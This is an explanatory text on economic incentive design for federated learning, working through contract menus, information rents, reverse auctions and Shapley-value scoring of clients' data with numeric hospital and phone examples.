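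| Posts the best menu | 36, 40, 4 | 4, 8, 0 | 24 | 26 |
| Excludes costly clients | 36, 36, 0 | None | 18 | 18 |

### Why the server buys less from costly clients

When the small offer is 9 samples, the last sample from a costly client is worth barely more than the 2 cents it costs. If the server gives up that sample, it loses about 0.06 cents on the costly client and saves 1 cent of rent on a cheap one. As the small offer shrinks, each sample the server gives up is worth more. Cutting the offer from 5 samples to 4 is still worthwhile, because the server loses 0.83 cents and saves 1. Cutting it from 4 to 3 would lose 1.22 cents to save 1, so the server stops at 4.

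The server has no similar reason to cut the 36 samples in the large offer. No client has lower costs than the cheap type, so buying those samples from the cheap type gives nobody a rent.

Each cheap client earns 5 cents less under this menu than it would if the server bought the efficient quantities. Costly clients earn nothing either way. Clients therefore lose 2.5 cents each on average, of which the server gains 1.5. The remaining cent is lost because the server doesn't buy some samples that are worth more than they cost.

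The model also changes, because high-cost clients now supply 4 of 40 samples instead of 9 of 45, so their weight in the average drops from 20% to 10%. This may be a bad trade for the server if their costs are high because they label carefully. The server might then want more samples from high-cost clients than from low-cost ones, but the constraints rule out any such menu. A menu based on cost alone works best when cost and data quality are unrelated.

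With more than two types, the server chooses each quantity so that one more sample from type i is worth

θ_i + (share of clients cheaper than type i ÷ share of type i) × (θ_i − θ_{i−1})

This total, called the virtual cost, is the client's own cost plus the rent that each of its samples creates for cheaper clients. For the costly clients above, it is 2 + 1 × 1 = 3 cents. For the hospitals with costs of 3 cents and 1 cent per record, the expensive type's virtual cost is 3 + 1 × 2 = 5 cents. *JSAM* (2026), which chooses clients and payments together for differentially private training, also uses virtual costs and groups clients by virtual cost thresholds.

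The order of virtual costs can differ from the order of real costs. Suppose 40% of clients have a cost of 1 cent, 10% a cost of 2 cents and 50% a cost of 3 cents. The middle type's virtual cost is 2 + 4 = 6 cents, because buying samples from this small group raises the rent paid to the much larger group of 1-cent clients. The costliest type's virtual cost is only 3 + 1 = 4 cents. Under the formula, the server would buy 1 sample from the middle type and 2.25 from the costliest, which the incentive constraints forbid. The server's best option is to make both types the same offer, of about 1.9 samples.

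### When to leave costly clients out

The server should exclude a type if even the best quantity from it is worth less than its virtual cost. With a value of 12√s this rarely happens, since a client's first sample is worth 12 cents, and the virtual cost of a costly client reaches 12 only when cheap clients outnumber costly ones by ten to one. Exclusion is more likely when the first samples are worth less. If every hospital record were worth 4 cents, the server would exclude the costly hospitals, because their virtual cost is 5 cents per record, even though their actual cost is only 3.

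Fixed costs make the server much more likely to exclude costly clients. A client sends an update of the same size whether it trains on 4 samples or 36, and a hospital needs the same legal review either way. Suppose joining costs every client 15 cents on top of its cost per sample, so each offer has to pay 15 cents more. The best menu for both types then earns 24 − 15 = 9 cents per client. A single offer of 36 samples for 51 cents attracts only cheap clients but earns more, at 10.5 cents. If the server knew everyone's costs, it would keep the costly clients, because each would still bring it 18 − 15 = 3 cents.

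Here the server excludes costly clients once the fixed cost passes 12 cents, although trade with them is worthwhile up to 18 cents. Simplifying the software or the paperwork could lower the fixed cost enough to bring this whole group back. The calculation also assumes that the excluded clients' data is similar to everyone else's. If they are the only ones with data on some group of patients, the loss to the model could be far larger than the loss calculated from 12√s.

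The example so far assumes that both types get nothing if they stay out. Wang and colleagues prove that a client with lower costs does at least as well by training alone as one with higher costs, because it can afford more data. Suppose cheap clients could make 6 cents by training alone. A rent of 4 cents would no longer keep them, so the server has to raise the payment for 36 samples to 42 cents. This better outside option leads the server to buy more from each costly client, 6 samples instead of 4, because a rent of 6 cents is already enough to keep cheap clients from taking the offer meant for costly ones.

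### Menus in laboratories and in regulation

The theory assumes that people write and choose offers as the model predicts. Hoppe and Schmitz, in *Do Sellers Offer Menus of Contracts to Separate Buyer Types?*, tested this in a laboratory with 954 participants, some of whom sold to buyers with private information. The results largely matched the theory. This is the best direct evidence for such menus, but in laboratory experiments the experimenters set the costs and probabilities, which a federated server would have to estimate.

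According to the consultancy Oxera, Britain's water regulator Ofwat and energy regulator Ofgem offered companies menus of cost-sharing terms to draw out honest cost forecasts. Anglian Water (2015), one of the companies Ofwat regulates, argued that Ofwat gave up this benefit in its 2014 price review, because companies made their final choices after seeing Ofwat's own cost assessments, too late for the choices to inform those assessments. An earlier deadline would have made companies commit to their figures first.

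The server also has to commit to its terms in advance. Once a client has picked 4 samples for 8 cents, the server knows that the client's cost is 2 cents per sample. It could then buy 5 more samples for 10 cents and gain 2 cents. But if lower-cost clients expect this second purchase, they will pick the small offer too, sell 9 samples in all for 18 cents, and make 9 cents instead of 4.

### If the server has the costs wrong

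The server needs to know which costs are possible and how common each one is. Tan, Tang and Yu (2025), in *A Renegotiable contract-theoretic incentive mechanism for Federated learning*, point out that the server may not know this at the start. Their server begins by treating all client types as equally likely and revises that guess as it watches the clients.

In the two-type case, the server loses little if it misjudges the share of low-cost clients. Suppose it designs its menu for a share of 50%. If the true share is 80%, the menu earns 28.8 cents per client, compared with 30 cents for the ideal menu. If the true share is 20%, it earns 19.2 cents, compared with 20. The server can also easily detect the error by counting how many clients pick each offer.

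A wrong guess about the highest cost is more serious, because the menu only just covers the costs of the costliest clients. If their cost is 2.1 cents per sample, 4 samples cost them 8.4 cents and they refuse the 8 cents offered. The server then keeps only the cheap clients, pays them 40 cents each, and earns 16 per client, less than if it had planned to exclude the costly ones. It can recognize the mistake when clients it expected to take the small offer turn down the whole menu. Paying 9 cents for the 4 samples would cover costs of up to 2.25 cents per sample. The payment for the large offer would also have to rise to 41 cents, so this protection would cost the server 1 cent per client.

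### If clients can invent samples or identities

The incentive constraints are based on what clients earn when they deliver the samples they promise. If the server cannot verify the count, any client can claim 36 samples, train on none and keep the full 40 cents. Clients' costs then no longer affect which contract they choose, so the menu stops separating types.

Clients may be overstating their sample counts if nearly all of them pick the large offer but the model improves far less than the claimed samples should allow. More clients would also pick the large offer if more of them had low costs than the server expected, but the model would then improve accordingly. Poor data could also limit the improvement, so the server needs some audit of the counts before it can accuse anyone.

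Even if clients report their sample counts honestly, the menu fails if one client can pose as several. The small offer pays 2 cents per sample and the large one only 1.11. A cheap client with 36 samples could split them among nine accounts, take the small offer nine times and collect 72 cents, for a profit of 36 cents instead of 4. Even two accounts would double its profit. If the 36 samples are worth 72 cents to the server, the server earns nothing from a client that uses nine accounts.

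*Consumer Strategies Limiting the Monopolist's Power* (Alger, 1999) studies a similar problem, in which a monopolist sells packages of different sizes. The standard two-type menu can fail if consumers may buy several packages, and the seller always earns less than if each could buy only one. The seller can still separate the types by making large packages cheaper per unit. The federated server is in a weaker position, because any offer that a costly client will accept pays at least 2 cents per sample, and a cheap client profits each time it repeats that offer. If the server cannot detect duplicate accounts, it may do better to settle for earning 18 cents by posting a single offer of 36 cents for 36 samples, which a cheap client gains nothing by repeating.

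If clients split themselves into several accounts, the server would see more clients than expected choosing the small offer. Splitting would be easier to spot if the accounts joined at the same time or sent similar updates. Attested phones make splitting harder because each account needs a genuine device. There are few enough hospitals for the server to check their identities, though a hospital group might still enrol each of its clinics separately.

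### If values do not add up

The server chose 36 and 4 samples by valuing each client's data separately. If the clients' data are interchangeable, the value depends on the total number of samples. With one cheap and one costly client, the pooled data are then worth 12√(36 + 4) = 75.9 cents instead of 72 + 24 = 96. The costly client's 4 samples add only 3.9 cents but cost the server 12 (8 in payment and 4 in rent for the cheap client), so the server would do better without them. In Ding and colleagues' model, where the value also depends on the total, a server that knows how many clients there are of each type hires only one type.

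Clients' data can also be worth more combined than separately. *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Zeng, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where three clients are worth 5, 10 and 15 alone but 100 as a group. A server that priced each client separately would buy too little data.

The value of a sample may also depend on when it arrives. *Carpe Diem* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes early periods of training in which too little data can lastingly damage the model, however much arrives later. A menu that pays the same in every round would then underpay for data in the early rounds.

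The server can look for these problems by measuring how much the clients who took the small offer improve the model's validation score, both with and without the other clients. If the clients' values are additive, the improvement is about the same in both cases. If it almost disappears when the others join, the server is paying for data it already has. If it grows, the server should buy more from these clients than the menu allows.

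## When clients differ in several ways or the mix of types is unknown

The menus above are designed for clients that differ only in a hidden cost per sample, and for a server that knows how common each cost is. Real clients also differ in speed, how much they mind losing privacy, and what an hour of computing costs them. A server running its first project may not know how common any of these traits are.

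### Why several traits break the order

A menu works by ranking clients from lowest to highest cost. Suppose each offer asks for both records and hours of training. Client P spends 1 cent per record and 30 cents per hour, while client Q spends 3 cents per record and 10 cents per hour. An offer of 50 records and 1 hour costs P 80 cents and Q 160. An offer of 10 records and 5 hours costs P 160 cents and Q 80, so neither client has the lower cost for every offer.

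With only these two clients, the server benefits because it can post both offers at 80 cents each, P and Q will choose different ones, and neither earns a rent. Rents become possible when there is also a client R that spends 3 cents per record and 30 cents per hour. If the server offers R 90 cents for 20 records and 1 hour, P could take that offer and gain 40 cents, and Q could gain 20. If it instead offers R 75 cents for 5 records and 2 hours, P's gain falls to 10 cents but Q's rises to 40. A change that lowers one client's rent raises the other's, so the server cannot tell which constraints bind until it has chosen the quantities.

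*Costly Multidimensional Screening* (2021) attributes the main difficulty in its proof to binding constraints between types that are not neighbours. According to *Identification and Estimation of Multidimensional Screening* (2014), the best menu generally gives some different types the same offer, and the server can then find that menu only numerically. Designs for federated learning mostly avoid this problem by reducing each client's traits to one number.

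### Ranking clients by cost and delay

Each client in Ding and colleagues' model has two private traits, its cost per example θ and the time t it needs to send an update. The server sets one deadline for all clients. A client that misses it receives no payment, even though it has already incurred the cost of training.

Training lasts for a fixed time T, so a shorter deadline allows more rounds. Let X be the number of examples that clients process over all rounds. If the server hires only clients with cost θ and time t, and sets the deadline at t, its total cost is

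γ₁ · (1/√X + t/T) + γ₂ · θX

The first part is a bound on the model's accuracy loss, which shrinks with more data and more rounds. The second is the payment. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ express how much the server cares about each. The best amount of data is X = (γ₁ / 2γ₂θ)^(2/3), and putting this back into the formula gives the index

G(θ, t) = γ₁t/T + 1.89 · γ₁^(2/3) · (γ₂θ)^(1/3)

A lower index is better. The index uses the cube root of the cost θ because the server buys fewer examples when they are expensive, so doubling θ raises the cost term by only 26%. With the settings in Ding and colleagues' simulation, G is about 675 times the sum of t and the cube root of θ.

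| Type | Cost per example, θ | Cube root of θ | Time, t | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| B | 9.3 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| C | 357.9 | 7.1 | 1.3 | 8.4 |
| D | 46.7 | 3.6 | 7.5 | 11.1 |
| E | 175.6 | 5.6 | 8.5 | 14.1 |

The server does best by hiring only type A. Waiting for B would more than double the length of every round, and C's examples cost twenty times as much but are no more useful.

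The index ranks clients by their value to the server, and the deadline keeps them from misrepresenting themselves. A slow client cannot pass as a fast one, because the server sees when the update arrives. Among clients that are fast enough, only θ affects which offer is most profitable, so they can again be ordered simply from lowest to highest cost.

### Why a head count is enough

Ding and colleagues compare a server that knows every client's type with one that knows only how many clients there are of each type. Both incur the same cost. The second server posts a single offer that sets A's deadline and pays A's cost per example. B, D and E are too slow to meet the deadline, and C would lose money. A client as fast as A but cheaper would have had a lower index, and the server would have targeted that client instead. So no client can profit from the offer, and the server pays no rent. It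 needs the counts only to decide how many examples to request from each A client.

This result differs from the previous section, where low-cost clients always earned a rent once the server also bought from high-cost ones. In that section, the value of additional data diminished separately for each client, which gave the server a reason to buy from everyone. Ding and colleagues pool all the data and treat examples as interchangeable, so one type can supply everything.

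They also put no limit on how many examples a client holds. Suppose a server needs 100 samples, and ten clients have a cost of 1 cent per sample while ten others have a cost of 2 cents. If the cheap clients hold at least 10 samples each, the server buys all 100 from them for 100 cents. If each client holds only 8, the server might buy the missing 20 by offering each costly client 4 cents for 2 samples. A cheap client could make 2 cents by taking that offer, so the server has to pay each cheap client 10 cents for its 8 samples instead of 8 cents. The server pays 140 cents in total, of which 20 are rent.

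### When the server knows only probabilities

Ding and colleagues' third server knows how likely each type is but not how many clients of each type are present. If each client has a one-in-five chance of being type A, an offer aimed only at A attracts nobody 51% of the time when there are three clients, 11% when there are ten, and 0.4% when there are twenty-five. In the simulation, getting no data costs the server about 41,900, fifteen times the 2,770 it pays when the offer works.

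The server can protect itself by making an offer that attracts several types, but it must then wait for the slowest of them and pay everyone at the rate of the costliest. Ding and colleagues restrict the server to one such offer because there is no formula for the optimal contract. In their simulations, the simpler contract costs the server little more than the optimal one, especially with many clients. As the number of clients grows, the risk of finding no A client disappears and the server can go back to hiring only A.

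The server can't choose the best group from a ranking of single types. With three clients, it chose types A, B, D and E, although C ranks above both D and E. Adding either C or E to A, B and D reduces the chance of getting no data to 0.8%. Adding C would raise the rate for everyone from 46.7 to 357.9 per example. Adding E raises it only to 175.6, but requires a deadline of 8.5 instead of 7.5. In the units of the table, the group with E has the lower total, at 5.6 + 8.5 = 14.1, compared with 7.1 + 7.5 = 14.6 for the group with C.

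### A weak benchmark

Ding and colleagues report that their contracts cut the server's cost by up to 73.72% compared with a uniform contract. The uniform contract uses E's deadline and C's rate, so the server waits for the slowest type and pays everyone as much as the costliest. The server's cost is 7.1 + 8.5 = 15.6 under that contract and 4.1 if it hires only A, which gives the reported saving.

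But their best contract for a known head count is also a single offer, with a better price and deadline. A server that posted one offer suited to both A and B would score 2.6 + 4 = 6.6, and the saving against that benchmark would be 38%. The figure therefore mostly measures the value of knowing whom to recruit, and hardly measures the value of offering a choice. The simulated job is also tiny. With 25 clients, the formulas imply that each of the five A clients trains on about one example per round.

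A second test trained a neural network on CIFAR-10 with 500 clients and used the measured accuracy loss in place of the bound. The saving was up to 45.69% when clients made 10 updates per round and 37.37% when they made 50. This is better evidence that the contract works beyond the theoretical formula, but it was compared with the same kind of uniform contract, and the model assumes that all clients' data come from the same distribution.

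### Adding the cost of privacy

Wu, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Incentivizing Differentially Private Federated Learning*, handle three private costs. Clients add noise to their updates, and each bears a computation cost θ and a privacy cost ρ for every sample. Communication works the other way. Every round has a fixed length and clients spend whatever time is left after training on sending the update, so a client that trains on more samples spends less energy on transmission. If this saves τ per sample, the client's cost of one more sample is

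θ − τ + ρ

A client with costs of 3, 1 and 2 and a client with costs of 2, 0 and 2 both need 4 per sample. The server doesn't have to tell them apart, because they would choose the same offer. With two possible values for each cost, there are eight types and 56 incentive constraints, but sorting the types by the amount they need per sample leaves only seven neighbouring pairs to compare. In the simulation, the two most costly types received the same offer.

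Unlike Ding and colleagues' server, this server buys from several types of client, because the model averages a separate diminishing benefit from each client. Clients therefore earn rents. When Wu, Ye and colleagues increased the number of types, clients earned more and the server earned less.

The method works because each of the three costs changes by a fixed amount with every extra sample. It would fail if the server also let clients choose how much noise to add for privacy, because the cheapest mix of samples and noise could then differ between clients. Costs that don't depend on the number of samples need separate treatment. *Towards Federated Learning in UAV-Enabled Internet of Vehicles* (2020), for example, pays drones to collect and train on data. It sorts them by the cost of covering one more location and compensates them separately for the cost of flying there.

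The server also needs to know how the costs are correlated across clients. Suppose computation costs half the clients 1 cent per sample and the other half 3 cents, and the same is true of privacy. If the clients with low computation costs have high privacy costs, and vice versa, every client's total is 4 cents and nothing relevant is hidden from the server. If the same clients have low costs for both, half the clients have a total of 2 cents and half have 6, and the server faces a large rent. Surveying each cost separately would give the same results in both cases.

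### If the assumed mix is wrong

*Trade Privacy for Utility* (2023) criticises contract designs, including the one by Ding and colleagues, for relying on prior knowledge of clients' private information. As with the two-type menu, the server's cost rises only a little if it misjudges how common each type is. Suppose the server aims its offer at A in the five-type example. If half as many A clients accept as it expected, its cost rises by only 7%, because lower payments offset part of the accuracy loss. If twice as many accept, its cost rises by 9%.

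Underestimating costs is again the worse mistake, and here it leaves the server with no data. If A's true cost is 1% higher than the offer allows for, every A client refuses and nobody else can accept. The same happens if the deadline is slightly too short, except that some clients may train first and then go unpaid. Raising both the price per example and the deadline by 10% as a precaution costs the server only about 6% in total. That margin is enough only if the server's estimates are roughly right, and a server that has never dealt with these clients may have none.

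### Letting clients name their price

In a reverse auction, sellers compete by stating how little they would accept. Suppose four hospitals hold equally good data, and taking part costs them 100, 140, 180 and 250 cents. Each submits a sealed bid, and the server hires the two lowest bidders. It pays each winner its critical payment, which is the highest bid that hospital could have made and still won. If every hospital bids its true cost, both winners get 180 cents.

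The hospital with a cost of 140 cents gains nothing by bidding 170, because it still wins and gets 180. If it bids 190, it loses the contract and misses a profit of 40 cents. The hospital with a cost of 180 could win by bidding 130, but its critical payment would then be 140 and it would lose 40 cents. A hospital's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid if it does, so bidding its true cost is best whatever the others do. The server pays 360 cents for work that costs 240, and the difference is again an information rent. If a fifth hospital with a cost of 150 joined, the server would pay only 300 cents.

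In real auctions, radio channels are limited and the value of a client's data depends on who else is chosen, so finding the best set of winners takes too long. Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Automated Auction Framework for Wireless Federated Learning Services Market*, therefore add clients one at a time. They rely on a theorem that such shortcuts are truthful if a winner that lowers its bid would still win and every winner receives its critical payment.

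Le, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *An Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning in Wireless Cellular network*, also use critical payments. They argue that phone owners can only accept or reject a contract, while an auction lets them bid on combinations of resources that suit them. An auction can also reveal more about clients, because a menu of contracts separates them only as finely as its list of offers allows, as Zeng and colleagues note.

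Some federated auctions pay winners what they bid, which is simpler but gives clients a reason to overbid. *Auction Based Clustered Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Computing System* (2021) gives a formula for the best bid when costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With five clients competing for one place, a client with a cost of 0.5 should bid 0.6. To calculate this bid, clients need to know how many rivals they have and how costs are distributed, so an unknown prior is a problem for them instead of the server.

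Critical payments also have weaknesses. If only two hospitals bid for two places, no losing bid sets the price, so the server needs a cap based on its own guess. Bidders can also cooperate to raise the payment. If the hospitals with costs of 140 and 180 cents belong to the same group, the second, which would have lost anyway, can bid 249 so that its partner gets 249 instead of 180.

### Truthful about cost, not about quality

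The hospitals in this example had equally good data. When quality varies, the server has to weigh each bid against what the client offers, and it often has to rely on the client's own report of that. In Jiao and colleagues' model, clients report their cost, the size of their dataset and how far its mix of classes departs from the population's. A larger claimed dataset makes a client more likely to win. Jiao and colleagues assume that clients never overstate their data, and treat overstatement as an attack outside their model.

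*FMore* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) similarly assumes that clients deliver what they bid, with a blacklist for those that don't. The server scores clients on resources such as data and bandwidth, subtracts the price, and hires those with the best scores. On a system of 31 clients and a server, this raised accuracy by 44.9% and cut training time by 38.4%. These results show what good selection can achieve when bids are accurate.

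Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026), in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, show why a truthful auction for costs fails here. Their buyer estimates a quantity with error V/n, where n is the number of samples and V measures how noisy the seller's data are. The buyer ranks sellers by price times V, hires the one with the lowest score, and pays it as much per unit of information as the runner-up asked. If the buyer knows every V, a seller does best by bidding its true cost.

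Suppose a seller has a cost of 2 cents per sample and a V of 10, the runner-up's score is 36, and the buyer minimises 3,600 times the error plus the payment. The buyer purchases 100 samples at 3.6 cents each, and the seller's profit is 360 − 200 = 160 cents. If the seller claims a V of 5, the buyer thinks it needs only 50 samples and pays 7.2 cents each. The payment is still 360 cents, but the seller's profit rises to 260 cents and the buyer's error doubles.

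Hu and colleagues test the delivered data and refuse payment if the data are noisier than the seller claimed. If the test is exact, sellers do best by reporting both cost and quality truthfully. If the test is accurate only for large samples, reports close to the truth become nearly optimal as the sample grows. A federated server can't apply this test directly because clients send it updates and keep their data.

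### Menu, auction or posted price

When the server knows roughly what clients' costs are, few mechanisms do better than a single posted price. In the hospital example, a server that posts a price of 150 cents hires the same two hospitals as it would in the auction and spends 60 cents less. At 130 cents only one hospital accepts, and at 200 cents three accept, so the server has to turn one away or pay for all three. The auction costs more than a well-chosen price but removes the risk of choosing a bad one. A menu is worth its extra complexity when the server wants different amounts of data from different clients and knows enough about them to set the rents.

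| Mechanism | Where it fits | What the server has to know | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price with a deadline | Many clients with interchangeable data, of whom one group can supply enough | What that group will accept, and roughly how many will | A price or deadline that is slightly too tight attracts nobody |
| Contract menu | Clients with different costs, several of whom the server needs | Which costs are possible, how common each is, and how several costs occur together | The traits don't reduce to one number, or the mix changes |
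| Reverse auction | Organisations the server can identify, with more bidders than places | A sensible cap on the price | Too few bidders, cooperation between them, or false claims about quality |

A server with no prior can start with an auction and use the bids to design a later menu or price. *Intelligent Agents for Auction-based Federated Learning* (2024) notes that many existing reverse auctions choose winners and payments for only one round of training. If clients expect that a low bid may reduce the price they are offered in later rounds, bidding their true cost is no longer clearly best. The server can avoid this problem by using one group's bids only to set terms for clients outside that group.

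## Finding out how good a client's data are

A server can use a truthful auction to learn what a client's data cost, but two hospitals that both ask 2 cents per record may send updates of very different value. The server also wants to know the quality of each client's data because quality affects the model itself, while cost affects only what the server pays.

A menu of contracts cannot separate two hospitals that have equal costs but different data quality, because every contract gives both the same profit. The hospital with careless labels can choose whichever contract the careful one chooses. To sort clients by quality, the server has to pay for something that costs a client less to provide when its data are better.

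### Fewer passes for better data

In the contract by Kang and colleagues, the server pays phone owners for processor speed. Phones with better data are assumed to need fewer passes over them in each round. An owner who accepts a reward R for running at speed f gets

R − log(1/ε) · ζ · c · s · f² − E

where ε, a number between 0 and 1, measures the quality of the data and log(1/ε) is the number of passes. Each pass uses ζ·c·s·f² units of energy, and sending the update uses E.

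Suppose client G needs two passes per round and client B needs four, and a pass at speed f costs f² cents. The server wants speed 3 from G and speed 1 from B. It offers B 4 cents, which just covers B's cost. G could take that offer, run at speed 1 for 2 cents and keep the other 2, so the server has to pay G 18 + 2 = 20 cents for speed 3. B won't take G's offer, because four passes at speed 3 would cost it 36 cents. This works like the menu for private costs, except that the low-cost client is the one with better data.

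Kang and colleagues simulated 100 owners who held random parts of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The owners belonged to ten equally common types, and the accuracy of their data ranged from 20% to 92%. In the results shown for four of the types, owners earned most from the offer meant for their own type. The server's profit fell when the highest accuracy in the population dropped from 98% to 78%. Kang and colleagues calculated these profits and payoffs from their model and gave no accuracy figure for a trained network, so the simulation doesn't show that the menu of offers improves a trained network. The formula for the number of passes is also only a relative scale, because if ε is simply the accuracy, an owner at 92% needs 0.08 of a pass.

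The assumed link between quality and passes is also doubtful. It assumes that poor data can bring the model to the same fixed accuracy with more passes, so the server values good data only because they save time. In reality, extra passes over wrong labels train the model to give wrong labels. B can also cheat by taking G's offer and running two passes instead of four. B would then spend 18 cents and receive 20, so the menu sorts clients only if the server can check the number of passes as well as the speed.

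The simplified version of the published programme for computing this menu also contains a slip. It requires every type to break even exactly, but that condition should probably apply only to the lowest type. The programme also requires each type to be indifferent between its own offer and the next lower one. In the example, the break-even condition sets G's payment at 18 cents, while the indifference condition sets it at 20. The two agree only if B runs at speed zero, which the programme's time limit rules out. One of the paper's lemmas imposes the participation constraint on the lowest type alone, and the reward formula printed below the programme gives G 20 cents.

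### When good data cost more

Careful labelling takes work, so better data may cost more overall. Suppose G also spends 20 cents per round on labelling, whatever its speed. Running at speed 3 now costs G 38 cents but costs B only 36, so B would take any offer at that speed that G accepts. The server could instead ask G for speed 4, which costs G 52 cents and B 64. B would refuse that offer, but the server would pay 14 cents more for speed it didn't want. Or the server could keep G at speed 3 and raise B's payment from 4 cents to 6, but then B, the client with worse data, earns the rent.

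The server can still sort clients here because each increase in speed costs G less than it costs B. Economists call this the single-crossing condition. The condition fails when careful hospitals spend more on every record than careless ones do. The server then cannot buy more records from the careful hospitals than from the careless ones, as with the menus for private costs.

An ordinary reverse auction makes matters worse because the lowest bid wins. Suppose the server will hire one of two hospitals to supply 100 records. The careful hospital's records cost it 300 cents and are worth 600 to the server, while the careless hospital's cost 100 and are worth 150. The careless hospital wins, collects 300 cents and delivers data worth 150. *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns* (Lopomo, Persico and Villa, 2023) proposes an auction with a floor price. With a floor of 300 cents, both hospitals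 bid 300 and the server picks one at random. The data it gets are worth 375 cents on average, so it earns an average of 75 cents instead of losing 150.

Manelli and Vincent (1995), in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, found that when sellers have private information about quality, a buyer often does best by making them take-it-or-leave-it offers one at a time. Here, offering 300 cents to a hospital chosen at random would also earn the server 75 cents. Both methods stop the careless hospital from undercutting the careful one, but the server still has to measure quality to find out which hospital is careful.

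### Scoring updates on a validation set

The server can measure the quality of clients' data most directly by testing their updates on a validation set. Let v(S) be the gain in validation accuracy when the server adds only the updates from the clients in group S.

Suppose hospitals A and B each hold 135 ordinary scans and hospital C holds 30 scans of patients with a rare disease. Each hospital's scans help only with patients like its own. A or B alone raises accuracy on ordinary patients by 20 percentage points. Together they raise it by 30, because their scans partly overlap. C raises accuracy on rare patients by 40 points. If 90% of the patients in the validation set are ordinary, A or B alone raises overall validation accuracy by 18 points, A and B together by 27, C by 4, and all three by 31.

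Testing each update alone ignores the overlap, so the scores add up to 40 instead of 31. *Leave-one-out* measures how much worse the model would be without a client. It credits A and B with only the 9 points that the other cannot replace, and the scores add up to 22. If A and B held identical scans, both would score zero, even though the model needs one of them.

The *Shapley value* averages a client's contribution over all the groups it could join. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) gives the formula:

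φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain client i, where |S| is the size of the group and n is the number of clients. Equivalently, φ_i is the average amount that client i adds when it joins, if the clients join one at a time in random order. A adds 18 points if it joins before B and 9 if it joins after, so its Shapley value is 13.5.

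| Hospital | Alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Shapley value if both patient groups count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 9 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| B | 18 | 9 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 22 | 31 | 35 |

Shapley values add up to the total gain. Clients that contribute equally to every group get equal scores, and a client that never adds anything gets zero. These properties make the scores fair only with respect to v. C scores 4 because few validation patients have the rare disease. If none did, C would score zero under all three methods. If the server wants a model that works for patients with this disease, it has to include enough of them in the validation set, or give them more weight, before it scores the clients.

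Shapley values can also reward manipulation. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that clients may split their data to raise their payout. If A enrols twice with the same 135 scans, each account has a Shapley value of 7.5, so A collects 15 instead of 13.5, and B's value falls to 12. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) criticises existing valuation methods more broadly, because most accept submitted data without verifying or encouraging honesty.

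### The number of groups

With n clients there are 2^n groups to evaluate. Three hospitals form 8 groups, but 16 clients form 65,536 and 20 form more than a million. In its strictest form, the Shapley value requires training a separate model for each group. A version that needs less computation trains one model, combines the saved updates from each round in different ways, and averages the resulting scores across rounds. In tests with nine clients on four image collections, Jaramillo Velez and colleagues found that this version ranked clients almost exactly as full retraining did, with rank correlations of 0.97 to nearly 1, compared with 0.48 to 0.75 for leave-one-out.

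Even without retraining, the exact calculation soon becomes impractical as clients are added. In *Rewarding the Heroes*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) needed about five hours for 16 clients on eight high-end graphics processors. The usual shortcut is to sample joining orders at random, but sampling 10,000 orders for 100 simulated hospitals with chest X-rays still took Cheng and colleagues more than five hours. *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (2025) samples groups in a more structured way, using only the server's test data and the updates that clients already send.

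Their own method took 14 seconds. It clusters clients whose updates point in similar directions, estimates each cluster's Shapley value from 50 random orders, and divides that value among the cluster's members. In the test with 16 clients, its ranking had a correlation of 0.985 with the exact ranking.

### Rare data look distant

A server can avoid evaluating groups of clients by measuring how far each client's data or update is from a reference. In the hospital example, 90% of the target patients are ordinary and 10% have the rare disease. Adding up the absolute differences from these shares gives a distance of 0.2 for A and B, which have only ordinary patients, and 1.8 for C, which has only rare ones. A payment based on closeness would therefore favour A and B. Yet the three hospitals' combined 300 scans exactly match the target mix only because C takes part.

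Cheng and colleagues call this the "Hero Penalty" and measured it for two defences that discard or discount unusual updates. Krum, which favours updates close to their neighbours, ranked a client with rare, useful data above another honest client only 32% of the time on handwriting data. Trimmed averaging did so 36% of the time on chest X-rays. Random scores would do so 50% of the time. The new method did so 98% and 99% of the time.

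The method measures the quality of a client's data by comparing its update with the direction that would most reduce the error on the validation set. Within a cluster, a client's share of the reward grows exponentially with this score, so a client that scores 0.25 higher than another receives about 148 times as much. But the score also depends on the size of the update. A client that doubled its update could raise its score from 0.25 to 0.5, which would increase its share relative to the others in its cluster by the same factor. The theory doesn't cover clients that change their updates to earn more, and the method relies on a trusted, representative validation set.

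Similarity to the average update is an especially poor measure. In the tests by Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, its rank correlation with the round-by-round Shapley values was below 0.1 on three of the four image collections and 0.21 on the fourth. Distance measures are more useful when the goal is to find similar data. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) tests for data that match a learner's own, which suits a hospital that wants a model for its own patients. A server that is missing some group of patients needs data that differ from what it already has.

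### Scores that work with secure aggregation

Most of these methods require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. A client can still test four models: the one from before the round, the one from after it, the earlier model plus the client's own update, and the later model minus that update. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues construct two scores from these.

The first, Fair-Private, averages a client's value on its own and its leave-one-out value, then rescales the results to add up to the total gain. For hospital A this gives (18 + 9) / 2 = 13.5, and in this example all three scores equal the Shapley values. With nine clients, the rank correlation with the true Shapley values was between 0.83 and 0.98. But each client computes its own score and can inflate it.

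The second, Everybody-Else, scores each client using the other clients' reports. Each client reports how much the full group gains over that client alone, and how much the group gains without that client. The server shares the credit from both reports equally among the other clients. In the hospital example, A and B score 11.1 each and C scores 8.75, which are closer together than the Shapley values. A client that adds nothing is still paid, and in one three-client example in the paper it receives a quarter of the total.

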